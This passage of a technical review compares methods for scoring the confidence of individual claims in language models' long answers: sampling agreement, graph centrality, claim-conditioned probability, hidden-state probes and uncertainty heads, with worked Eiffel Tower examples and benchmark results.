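| is silent | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| contradicts the claim | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If a sample doesn't address the claim, its entailment score is almost as low as if it contradicted the claim, and its non-contradiction score is almost as high as if it supported the claim. Contrasted entailment depends on the ratio of the entailment and contradiction probabilities, which are both small for such a sample. If the entailment probability of 0.06 and the contradiction probability of 0.04 were swapped, the score would drop from 0.60 to 0.40, although the NLI model's probability for "neutral" would be unchanged.

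This can change the order of claims. Suppose the answer also gave the weight of paint on the tower correctly, and that two samples support this detail while eight leave it out. The two claims would score as follows:

| Claim | Entailment | Non-contradiction | Contrasted entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1887 (false; 6 support, 4 contradict) | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Weight of the paint (true; 2 support, 8 silent) | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

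Here entailment gives the wrong order because it penalises a true detail that most answers don't need to include. Non-contradiction has the opposite weakness of giving a high score to any invented detail that the other samples don't contradict.

In practice the second weakness seems to be worse. Bouchard and colleagues compared the three measures on five models and two datasets, and entailment ranked claims best in all ten combinations. The AUROC for non-contradiction was 0.03 to 0.09 lower. A likely reason is that invented claims often don't contradict each other. Different samples can credit someone with different awards, for example, and a person can win several. A claim's absence from other samples is therefore some evidence against it, though weaker than a contradiction.

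### Finding the best match in each sample

NLI models may work less well on long texts. The second family therefore splits the samples too, compares the claim with each piece of a sample, and keeps only the highest result. If $\delta(y_j)$ is the list of pieces in sample $y_j$, and $\eta$ is the chosen measure of consistency, the confidence is

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{s' \in \delta(y_j)} \eta(s', s)$$

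For the claim that the tower stands in Paris, the program would pick out the sentence about Paris from each sample and ignore the rest. LUQ-Pair does this by comparing individual sentences and scoring entailment against contradiction.

Taking the maximum makes non-contradiction nearly useless. Almost every sample contains a sentence about something else, which doesn't contradict the claim, so almost every claim gets a high score. This fits the results on science and geography questions, where matched sentences with non-contradiction had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.50 for all five models, no better than guessing. With entailment, the range was 0.57 to 0.67.

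Matching also takes a lot of computation because the program compares every piece of the answer with every piece of each sample. For an answer with 25 claims and ten samples of the same length, matching needs $10 \times 25^2 = 6{,}250$ comparisons, while the simplest family needs 250. Bouchard and colleagues therefore tried matching only on sentences. In their tests, sentences were harder to score than claims, and no sentence-level score from any family exceeded an AUROC of 0.72.

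### Turning a claim into a question

Instead of looking for a claim in other long answers, a program can ask the model about it directly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. A language model writes a question to which the claim is the answer, and the model under test then answers the question several times. A program groups answers that entail one another, so that "1889" and "in the year 1889" count as the same. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

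$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Low entropy means high confidence. For example, a model might be asked six times when the Eiffel Tower opened to the public. If four answers give 1889 and two give 1887, the entropy is 0.64. It would be 0 if all six agreed and $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ if all six differed.

Bouchard and colleagues also tested versions that replace entropy with the average consistency between the first answer to the question, $a_0$, and the other answers, $a_j$:

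$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \eta(a_0, a_j)$$

This formula doesn't include the claim itself, so it measures how consistently the model answers rather than its confidence in the claim. If the model answers 1889 every time, the false claim that the tower opened in 1887 gets the highest possible score because the answers agree perfectly.

The question-based scores did badly in the tests, with a best AUROC of 0.56 to 0.65 depending on the model and dataset. Bouchard and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the claims. They give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". If the question is what her profession was, the model can correctly answer comedian, writer or presenter, and the differing answers are mistaken for uncertainty. If the question is whether she was an actor, it reveals the answer. A sentence listing all her professions would make a better question, because only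 the full list would be correct. Farquhar and colleagues got better results with larger units that each contained several facts. Some claims also make poor questions because they depend on context. In a manual check of 410 claims, 13 were hard to interpret without the surrounding text.

### Linking claims and answers in a graph

The fourth family also uses the company a claim keeps. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, build a network in four steps:

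1. The model writes one answer at temperature 0 and several more at temperature 1.
2. A language model splits these answers into claims and merges claims with the same meaning, which gives a single list.
3. For each claim and each answer, a language model decides whether the answer supports the claim. If it does, the program draws a line between them.
4. The program calculates how central each claim is in the network.

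The simplest measure of centrality is degree, the number of lines that end at a claim. Dividing the degree by the number of answers gives the share of answers that support the claim, so plain counting is a special case of the method.

Closeness centrality takes distances into account as well. A claim is one step away from an answer that supports it and two steps away from any other claim in that answer. With $m$ answers, $n$ claims and $d(s,v)$ for the number of steps between claim $s$ and another point $v$, the version in the tests of Bouchard and colleagues is

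$$C(s) = \frac{m + 2(n-1)}{\sum_{v \neq s} d(s,v)}$$

The numerator is the smallest total distance possible, so a claim that every answer supports gets a score of 1.

A network built from the ten Eiffel Tower samples has five claims, because four samples add the claim that the tower opened in 1889. The numerator is $10 + 2 \times 4 = 18$. The claim about 1887 is one step from the six samples that support it and three steps from the other four. It is two steps from each of the three background claims and four steps from the claim about 1889, since no sample contains both years. Its distances add up to $6 + 12 + 6 + 4 = 28$, so its score is $18/28 = 0.64$. The claim about 1889 scores 0.56, the location 1.0, and the material and the name 0.90 each. The claims rank in the same order as with plain counting.

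The order can change when claims tie in degree, which often happens with few samples. Suppose two details each appear in only one answer out of five. The first detail's answer otherwise agrees with the rest, while the second's differs from them throughout. Both details have the same degree, but the first is closer to the other claims. In the data of Jiang and colleagues, false claims tended to be farther from other claims than true ones.

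The tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, using biographies and a set of questions on a wider range of subjects. With five answers per question, closeness raised AUROC over plain counting by 0.03 to 0.06. With ten answers, the advantage was smaller in every setting, between 0.02 and 0.05. A smaller advantage is expected if much of the benefit comes from breaking ties, because ties are rarer with more answers.

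### How the scores compare

Bouchard and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of the families. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick on two datasets, one with 500 requests for biographies and the other with 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model wrote one answer and ten sampled answers for every prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and labelled each claim using the matching Wikipedia article. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash was also being tested, GPT-4o relabelled a sample of the claims, and the two models agreed on 89% to 92% of them. The study left out subjective claims.

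The table shows the range across the five models, using the best version of each family for each model. The last column gives the number of language-model calls needed after the first answer, if that answer contains 25 claims.

| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against each sampled answer | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Graph of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 |
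| Claim turned into a question | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |

The best score for each combination of model and dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80. At 0.80, a false claim still ranks above a true one in about a fifth of pairs, and at 0.67 this happens in about a third. These scores can help a reader decide which claims to check first, but they aren't accurate enough to replace checking.

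Comparing claims with whole answers by entailment was either the best method or within 0.01 of the best. The graph added almost nothing here, unlike in the earlier study. One probable reason is that Jiang and colleagues compared closeness with a count of yes-or-no verdicts, which produces many ties, while averaged NLI probabilities seldom tie. The graph method also needs about three times as many comparisons. On one small graphics processor, these took about 7.5 hours per model and dataset, compared with 2.5 hours for the simpler method. Entailment against whole answers is therefore the sensible default, as Bouchard and colleagues recommend.

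Ten samples are probably more than this method needs. Going from one sample to three raised AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. A program that counts yes-or-no verdicts may benefit from more samples. In Jiang and colleagues' results, going from five answers to ten raised the AUROC of plain counting by 0.02 to 0.03.

Calibration was weaker than ranking. Few claim-level scores had an expected calibration error below 0.1, and for entailment it ranged from 0.10 to 0.17. The share of samples that agree with a claim need not equal the chance that the claim is true. The gap between ranking and calibration was large for some of the graph measures. PageRank, which measures how often a random walk through the network visits each point, had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.77 but a calibration error of 0.63 to 0.78. Its values add up to 1 over the whole network, so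 each claim gets a tiny score even when the claims are ranked well.

For the same reason, an operator can't use one threshold for every method. On biographies by Llama 4, entailment had an F1 of 0.840 with its own best threshold, but 0.757 with the one that was best for closeness. Thresholds carried over much better between subjects. With the same method, using a threshold from the other dataset lowered F1 by at most 0.028.

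### When every sample contains the same error

Agreement can detect an error only if the error varies from one sample to another. If all ten samples had given 1887 as the opening year, the entailment, matching and graph methods would have scored that claim at or near 1.0. The email marketing services in the study by Huang and colleagues are a real example of this.

A comparison by Manakul and colleagues gives some idea of how much samples miss. They kept the method that asks a language model for a verdict, but gave it the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples. The samples were almost as good as the article for finding sentences with any error at all (93.4 against 93.6). They were worse for finding entirely false sentences in passages that weren't complete fabrications (53.2 against 65.3, where guessing would give 29.7). The correlation with human ratings of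 whole passages was also lower with the samples, at 0.78 against 0.86.

An early mistake can spread through an answer and produce a consistent but fictional story, and other samples may share its false premise. In an example from *IUQ*, Llama 3.3 wrote five answers about Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. One answer described him as an Irish architect and credited him with a firm, a tower and two awards. All 11 claims in that answer were false, but three of the five answers supported the claim that he was an architect.

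The method in *IUQ* tries to expose such stories by questioning the model about its own claims. A language model writes up to three questions about each claim, and the model answers each question several times in a separate session, without the original text. It then estimates how strongly the answers contradict the claim and those before it. For claim $c_i$, with questions $Q_i$ and an estimated contradiction $X_q$ between 0 and 1 for each question, the "faithfulness" is

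$$F(c_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{q \in Q_i} X_q$$

The program queried the model about Byrne's profession and got "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. The estimated contradiction scores were 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.83, so the claim's faithfulness was 0.17.

Doubt about an early claim then spreads to the later ones, with less effect the further away they are:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \bigl(1 - F(c_j)\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

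The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the effect fades. In the last step, the published formula for uncertainty is $U = S \cdot W$, where $S$ is the share of samples that support the claim. This can't be what was intended, because it would give no uncertainty to a claim that no sample supports, and more uncertainty to claims with more support. The experiments presumably used a different formula, perhaps with $1-S$ in place of $S$.

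Unlike the question-based scores above, this method compares the new answers with the original claims and keeps the evidence from the samples. Its AUROC on biographies, averaged over six models, was 0.864, compared with 0.833 for the share of supporting samples and 0.841 for closeness. On questions about better-known topics, the figures were 0.740, 0.723 and 0.714, respectively. Each test used only 50 topics. The improvement varied by model, and for GPT-4o on biographies, closeness scored 0.001 higher.

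The explanation that errors spread forward through an answer has less support than the method as a whole. On four of the models, removing the spread from one claim to the next lowered the average AUROC on biographies only from 0.856 to 0.849. Another test checked for contradictions with later claims instead of earlier ones. If contradictions mattered only because of earlier false premises, this version should have done no better than the share of supporting samples. It was worse than the full method in 11 of 12 settings, but on biographies it kept about two fifths of the full method's gain over that share. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from any second check for contradictions.

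The Byrne example also shows the limits of questioning. Civil engineer was no more correct than architect, so the separate session gave reason to doubt the claim but didn't supply the right occupation. Questioning worked less well on one of the awards, which got a faithfulness of 0.72 because the model's answers named other awards that didn't clearly conflict with the story. The samples were more useful for that claim, since only one answer in five supported it. Eight of the 11 false claims had support from two answers or fewer, so agreement alone would have made most of the story look doubtful.

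According to the paper, the extra questions require the language model to process about 47% more text than the graph method does. The graph method's total includes checking claims against Wikipedia, which is part of the experiment but not of ordinary use. Without that check, the increase is about 81%. The extra questions also fail to reveal an error if the model gives the same wrong answer when asked directly.

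This matters more if stronger models make fewer errors that vary between samples, but the evidence for that is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that the correlation between uncertainty and factual errors was weakest for GPT-4, the most accurate of the six models they tested. They suggest that GPT-4 declined more of the questions it was unsure about, which left few uncertain answers to detect. GPT-4o also had the lowest AUROC on biographies, both in *IUQ* and in the study by Bouchard and colleagues. But on science and geography, where GPT-4o was again the most accurate of the five models, its AUROC was the second highest.

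## Confidence from the model's probabilities and hidden states

Sampling uses only the text that a model produces. A program that runs the model directly can also read the probability the model gave to each word and the hidden states, which are the internal values from which the model computed that probability. A single answer provides both, so the program doesn't have to sample more answers. The hidden states might also reveal errors that every sample repeats.

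### Multiplying the probabilities of words

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and the answer so far. To turn these probabilities into a score for a claim, a program needs to know which words of the answer express the claim. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) had a language model split each answer into claims and then matched the words of each claim to the answer. The matching failed for about 5% of the claims by Vicuna 13b, one of the models they tested, partly because the splitting model had used words that weren't in the answer.

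The most direct score is the product of the probabilities of the claim's words $x_j$, where $x_{<j}$ is the text before each word:

$$P(C) = \prod_{j \in C} P(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

The product of the probabilities tends to be lower for a long claim because it has more factors below 1. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. Another score is the highest entropy of the model's probabilities at any position in the claim. Entropy is high when many words are about equally likely.

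Correcting for length leaves a harder problem. A model can hesitate over a word for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty:

- Which claim to make. After "It opened in", the model may be choosing between a year, a month and a city.
- Which words to use. "It is made of" and "It is built of" can begin the same claim.
- Which fact to give. The model may be undecided between 1887 and 1889.

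All three kinds of uncertainty lower the probability of the words, but only uncertainty about the fact is a reason to doubt the claim. The table below shows invented probabilities for two claims from the Eiffel Tower answer. Its last column is the geometric mean, which is the inverse of perplexity.

| Claim | Probability of each word | Product | Mean per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1887 (false) | 0.90, 0.55, 0.90, 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
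| It is made of wrought iron (true) | 0.90, 0.50, 0.50, 1.00, 0.54, 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.70 |

The product ranks the false claim above the true one. The mean ranks them correctly but gives them similar scores, because the model had several good ways to begin the sentence about iron.

### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues designed claim-conditioned probability (CCP) to keep only the uncertainty about the fact. It estimates how likely the model is to give this particular fact, assuming that it is going to give a fact of this kind. The method works as follows:

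1. For each word in the claim, the program takes the ten most likely words at that position, including the one the model wrote.
2. It puts each alternative in place of the original word and cuts the text off there. An NLI model then compares this text with the original, cut off at the same point.
3. If the new text entails the original, the alternative has the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the alternative is a different fact of the same kind. If the result is neutral, the alternative belongs to some other claim, and the program ignores it.
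4. The program divides the probability of the alternatives with the same meaning, $E_j$, by the probability of those alternatives plus the contradictory ones, $D_j$:

$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in E_j} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k \in E_j \cup D_j} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}$$

5. Function words such as "in" get a value of 1. The claim's confidence is the product of the values of all its words. (The published score is 1 minus this product, so it measures uncertainty.)

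Suppose the model's probabilities after "It opened in" are these:

| Next word | Probability | Compared with "It opened in 1887" |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 0.36 | same meaning |
| 1889 | 0.24 | contradiction |
| May | 0.22 | neutral |
| Paris | 0.18 | neutral |

"May" and "Paris" drop out, and the year gets 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24) = 0.60. At the word "opened", the alternatives either mean the same ("debuted") or begin a different claim ("stands"), so its value is 1 and the whole claim scores 0.60. In the claim about iron, the only contradictory alternative is "steel" (probability 0.06) in place of "wrought". That claim scores 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90, so the true claim now scores well above the false one.

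In this example, CCP gives the year the same score as the ten samples did. Repeated sampling estimates the probabilities that CCP takes directly from the model, but the two scores can differ because CCP's probabilities depend on the text already written. After an early mistake, the model may assign fairly high probability to the details that follow from it, whereas a new sample can avoid the mistake.

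Ignoring neutral alternatives can also inflate the scores of invented details, because these are often compatible with each other. If a model's probability is split among five awards, CCP may discard four of them as neutral and give the invented one a high score. CCP is better suited to numbers and dates, because one value usually rules out the others. In an example from the paper, a biography says Madonna won 20 Grammy Awards. CCP correctly flags the number, while the plain product flags a true claim instead.

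Fadeeva and colleagues asked models for biographies of 100 famous people and labelled the English claims with FActScore's automatic checker. The AUROC of CCP was 0.66 for Mistral 7b and Vicuna 13b, 0.71 for Jais 13b and 0.58 for GPT-3.5. The plain product's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.07 lower. CCP may have done worst on GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's service returned only five alternatives per position. On human labels in Chinese, Arabic and Russian, CCP had the highest AUROC for all four models tested, but its values ranged only from 0.56 to 0.68.

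People also labelled 100 of Vicuna's English claims. On these, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for FActScore's checker, which reads Wikipedia. CCP scored higher without using a reference work, but a difference of 0.06 on 100 claims could easily be chance.

Setting the scores of function words to 1 raised CCP's AUROC by 0.03. Giving the NLI model the whole preceding sentence, instead of only the preceding part of the claim, lowered it by more than 0.07. The size of the NLI model made little difference. With an NLI model of 350 million parameters, writing the biographies and computing CCP took 8% longer than writing them and computing the plain product. With one of 22 million, it took 3% longer. These times exclude splitting the answer into claims. Fadeeva and colleagues didn't test calibration.

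*HalluEntity* (2025) tests probability scores on smaller units, using 18,785 labelled entities, such as names and dates, from biographies that ChatGPT wrote. The study computed each entity's uncertainty from its tokens with 17 language models. Scores that use the surrounding context did better overall than those that don't. But most or all of these models scored text they hadn't written. Fadeeva and colleagues warn that this biases the evaluation, because the text may differ greatly from what the scoring model would have written.

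### How a probe reads hidden states

Before a model computes the probabilities for the next token, it processes the text in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes this list and predicts whether the token is part of a false statement. The simplest kind is linear:

$$p_i = \sigma\bigl(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} + b\bigr)$$

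Here $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are weights learned from examples, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A high $p_i$ means the token is probably part of an error, so the token's confidence is $1-p_i$.

CCP and sampling need no training, whereas a probe must be trained on many answers in which someone has marked the errors. The easiest way to get these is to insert mistakes into correct text, but that seems to work badly. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2024) trained probes on tasks in which the model had to keep to a given source. Probes trained on inserted errors were poor at finding the errors that models make themselves, and probes trained on one task were poor at finding errors in another.

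The choice of layer seems to matter less. In the same study, probes reached 95% of their best performance as early as layer 4. Other researchers take hidden states from near the end of the model or combine several layers.

A program then has to turn token scores into a score for a claim. It can take the mean over the claim's tokens, or the maximum, so that one suspicious token is enough to flag the claim. A probe can also be trained to score the claim as a unit, though its score doesn't show which word is wrong. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) classes the probes in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) as this type because they give each claim a single factuality score.

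### Finding invented names, dates and citations

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on entities, such as people, organisations, places, dates and citations, instead of claims. A program has to wait for a complete sentence before splitting it into claims, and the splitting rewrites the text, so the claims no longer line up with tokens. An entity has clear boundaries, and a probe can score it as soon as the model writes it. In "It opened in 1887", only the year could be wrong, so its score can be used as the claim's score. Longer claims may contain several entities.

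Obeso and colleagues collected examples using LongFact, a set of 2,280 factual prompts from the study that introduced SAFE, and about ten times as many new prompts that they wrote. Several open models answered the prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked the entities in each answer and labelled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

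These labels contain a fair number of errors. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, Claude found 729 of 904 (80.6%), but also flagged 15.8% of the entities they hadn't changed.

The probe sits 95% of the way through the layers, which would be layer 30 in a model with 32. Its training minimises this loss:

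$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_{s}\text{BCE}\Bigl(y_s,\ \max_{i \in s} p_i\Bigr)$$

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its label. The first sum covers every token, and the weight $w_i$ makes tokens inside entities count ten times as much as the others. The second sum covers each entity $s$ but uses only its highest-scoring token, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong, and a penalty on every token would train the probe to flag "born" as well. The factor $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learns first from all the tokens and then increasingly from the highest-scoring one in each entity.

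Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version of the probe with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small sets of trainable weights to the layers before the probe. For Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, they compared both versions with perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy. In the long-form tests, an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. The table gives AUROC, and its "word probabilities" column shows the better of perplexity and entropy.

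| Test | Model | Word probabilities | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | 8B | 0.760 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| | 70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 8B | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| | 70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| | 70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
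| MATH, worked solutions | 8B | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| | 70B | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes' advantage is largest on long answers, including medical ones, which weren't in the training data. For the 8B model, entropy did better than the linear probe on short answers, and semantic entropy did slightly better on mathematics. This may be because a short answer states one fact and leaves little choice of topic, so its probabilities contain less of the noise that CCP is meant to remove.

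Even the best probe makes many mistakes. The LoRA probe on the 70B model finds 72% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact answers when its threshold is set so that it also flags 10% of the supported ones. In an answer with 100 entities, 20 of them hallucinated, it would flag about 14 of the 20 and 8 of the other 80. Roughly a third of its warnings would be false, and it would miss about six hallucinations. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use.

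Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. On short answers, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on short ones. On long answers, probes trained on short ones stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long ones, even with more examples. This is a drawback because short answers are much cheaper to label.

Unlike a linear probe, LoRA alters the model's weights and can therefore change what it writes. A penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities mostly solves this. With a medium-strength penalty, the 8B model wrote almost as before and kept its score on a general knowledge test, and the AUROC was still 0.890.

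### Uncertainty heads

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) scores claims with a larger add-on called an uncertainty head. It is a small transformer, the same kind of network as the language model, with about 10 million parameters. The language model stays frozen, so its answers don't change.

The head's main input is attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. It doesn't use hidden states. For each token, the head receives the attention weights to a few preceding tokens, from every layer, and the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A marker shows which tokens belong to the claim. The head processes the whole sequence, averages the results over the claim's tokens and returns the probability that the claim is a hallucination.

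For training, Shelmanov and colleagues had GPT-4o split answers into claims and label each one as supported, unsupported or unknown. GPT-4o reasoned about each claim before giving a one-word verdict, apparently relying on its training rather than a search. Labelling one model's answers to 3,300 biography prompts cost about $100.

The next table shows how well each method finds unsupported claims from Mistral 7B, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing gets a score equal to the share of claims that are unsupported, so its score varies by subject. SAPLMA is an older probe, from 2023, that does read hidden states. Both SAPLMA and the head were trained only on biographies.

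| Subject | Guessing | Product of word probabilities | CCP | SAPLMA | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The head beat CCP on every subject and SAPLMA on all but landmarks. It also transferred between languages. A head for Gemma 2 9B, trained only on English biographies, scored 0.58 in Russian, 0.54 in Chinese and 0.44 in German, while CCP scored 0.49, 0.44 and 0.31. The Russian and Chinese prompts came from the benchmark for LM-Polygraph, a software library that runs many uncertainty methods under the same conditions.

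Hidden states may not always be the best input. When Shelmanov and colleagues gave the same head hidden states instead of attention and probabilities, its score on biographies fell from 0.642 to 0.582. Adding hidden states to the other inputs lowered the score to 0.589. They attribute this to overfitting, because hidden states contain a lot of information about the subject and the head began to memorise its training examples after one to three passes. Obeso and colleagues got good results on unseen medical prompts from hidden states alone, but they used a linear probe, which can memorise much less, and a wider mix of subjects.

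### Falsehood or unfamiliar names

A probe could do well on these tests by detecting unfamiliar names rather than falsehood. Names that a model invents usually appear rarely or never in its training data, so such a probe would flag many of them. It would also flag true statements about obscure people.

Obeso and colleagues mention earlier research that found directions in the hidden states corresponding to whether a model knows an entity. These directions influence whether the model answers a question or declines, so a probe could easily pick up the same signal. The training labels make this more likely because "Insufficient Information" counts as hallucinated. A real but obscure person with no web page would therefore get the same label as an invented one.

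The hardest errors for such a probe would be false statements made entirely of familiar parts. "Gustave Eiffel designed the Brooklyn Bridge" names a real person and a real bridge, and only the connection between them is wrong. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors are of this kind and that their method doesn't reliably identify them. Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase when it couldn't attribute an error to one entity, so the training data include some of these cases. But the overall AUROC doesn't show how well the probes handle them.

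The best evidence that probes detect more than unfamiliar names comes from mathematics. MATH solutions contain no discrete entities, and the probes were not trained on any mathematical examples, yet the linear probe's AUROC was 0.845 for the 8B model and 0.864 for the 70B model. Solution length could explain some of this performance. A solution's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, so longer solutions have more chances of a high score, and harder problems tend to have longer solutions and more wrong answers. The probe could also be detecting the model's uncertainty, which semantic entropy measures about as well for the 8B model.

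Probes also work well on text written by other models. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models, then ran each model with its probe on answers that the other four had written. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. If the probes depended on the writing model's internal uncertainty, AUROC should have dropped much more, because the reading model receives only the finished text. The signal must come largely from how the text compares with what the reading model learned in training.

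Larger models were better readers, and their answers were harder to judge. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small reader may lack the information needed to recognise true statements in a larger model's answer. If so, the probes treat some true statements as errors only because they are unfamiliar to the reader.

Gupta and Buscaldi argue that an outside model can find errors better than the model that wrote the answer. Their classifiers label each token as the first token of a hallucination, a later one, or neither. First tokens are the hard ones to find because they make up only 2.4% of the tokens in one test set. The area under the precision-recall curve for first tokens was 0.362 when SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) read its own answers and 0.471 when Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) read them.

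Gemma 2 may simply be the more capable model, so Gupta and Buscaldi also had SmolLM2 read answers by the larger Mistral 7B. SmolLM2's best score was 0.242, compared with 0.221 for Mistral on its own answers. But that test had only 57 first tokens and one training run per classifier, and Mistral did better on its own text with the two simplest classifiers. This suggests that an outside reader can be competitive, but not that it is generally better.

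They also found that their method for choosing layers wasn't necessary. A random set of layers gave equal or higher precision, recall and F1 on SmolLM2's text with all four classifiers they tried. As with the probes of CH-Wang and colleagues, useful information seems to be spread over much of the network.

Detecting hallucinations may not require a probe. *Enoki* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, prompted to find hallucinations without any training for the task, had an AUROC of 0.776 on the entities in *HalluEntity*. The best version of the paper's own method, which extracts facts from the text and verifies them explicitly, reached 0.797.

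### Do internal signals add anything to samples?

Obeso and colleagues compared probes with sampling on the same answers, and the probes did clearly better on long answers. But their sampling method was a version of semantic entropy, not the stronger method of checking entailment against whole sampled answers. Shelmanov and colleagues didn't include any sampling method. Bouchard and colleagues did test entailment, but their results can't be compared with Obeso's probe results because they used different models and labels, and scored claims instead of entities.

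The comparison is also uneven because probes learn from labelled examples. In Obeso and colleagues' study, the same procedure produced the training and test labels, so a probe can score better by learning Claude's labelling habits, including its mistakes. Sampling scores aren't trained, so they can't gain in this way. A fairer test would use the same labels to train a classifier on the sampling results. Until someone does this, the evidence shows only that a trained probe ranks entities better than some untrained scores, not that hidden states hold information that can't be obtained from samples.

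There is also little reason to expect probes to catch every error that all samples repeat. Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty heads can't solve this problem when a model has learned false information in training, because the model then gives wrong answers with high confidence. A reader with different training might do better on such errors, but only if it has learned the correct fact.

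A stronger argument for internal signals is that they take less computation. The table leaves out the computation needed to split an answer into claims, a step the entity probe doesn't need.

| Method | Access needed | Labelled examples | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment against samples | text only | none | five to ten more answers, plus NLI |
| CCP | probabilities of alternative words | none | 3% to 9% more time |
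| Uncertainty head | attention weights and probabilities | answers to thousands of prompts | 5% more time |
| Linear probe | hidden states | thousands of answers | almost none |

A probe is therefore the natural first choice for someone who runs an open model and has suitable labelled data. Without labels, CCP is a reasonable alternative, although it ranks claims less well. Companies that offer models only as an online service don't usually give users access to hidden states or attention weights, so those users can only use sampling, any probabilities the service returns, or a second model that reads the answer.

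The second model can be a small open one with a probe. It has to process the finished text, which takes more compute than a probe inside the writing model but much less than generating ten new answers. The results of Obeso and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops little if the second model is about as capable as the writing model. If the writing model is much stronger, the second model would probably flag more true claims because it lacks the facts to recognize them.

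## Confidence the model states about its own claims

Asking the model how likely a claim is to be true takes less compute than sampling more answers. Researchers first tried this on short answers, either by reading the probability the model assigned to a verdict or by asking it for a number.

### Asking for a verdict or a number

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave a model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The claim's confidence score is the probability the model gives to "(A)" as its next token, for example 0.6 for "It opened in 1887". This takes one short call per claim but requires access to the model's probabilities.

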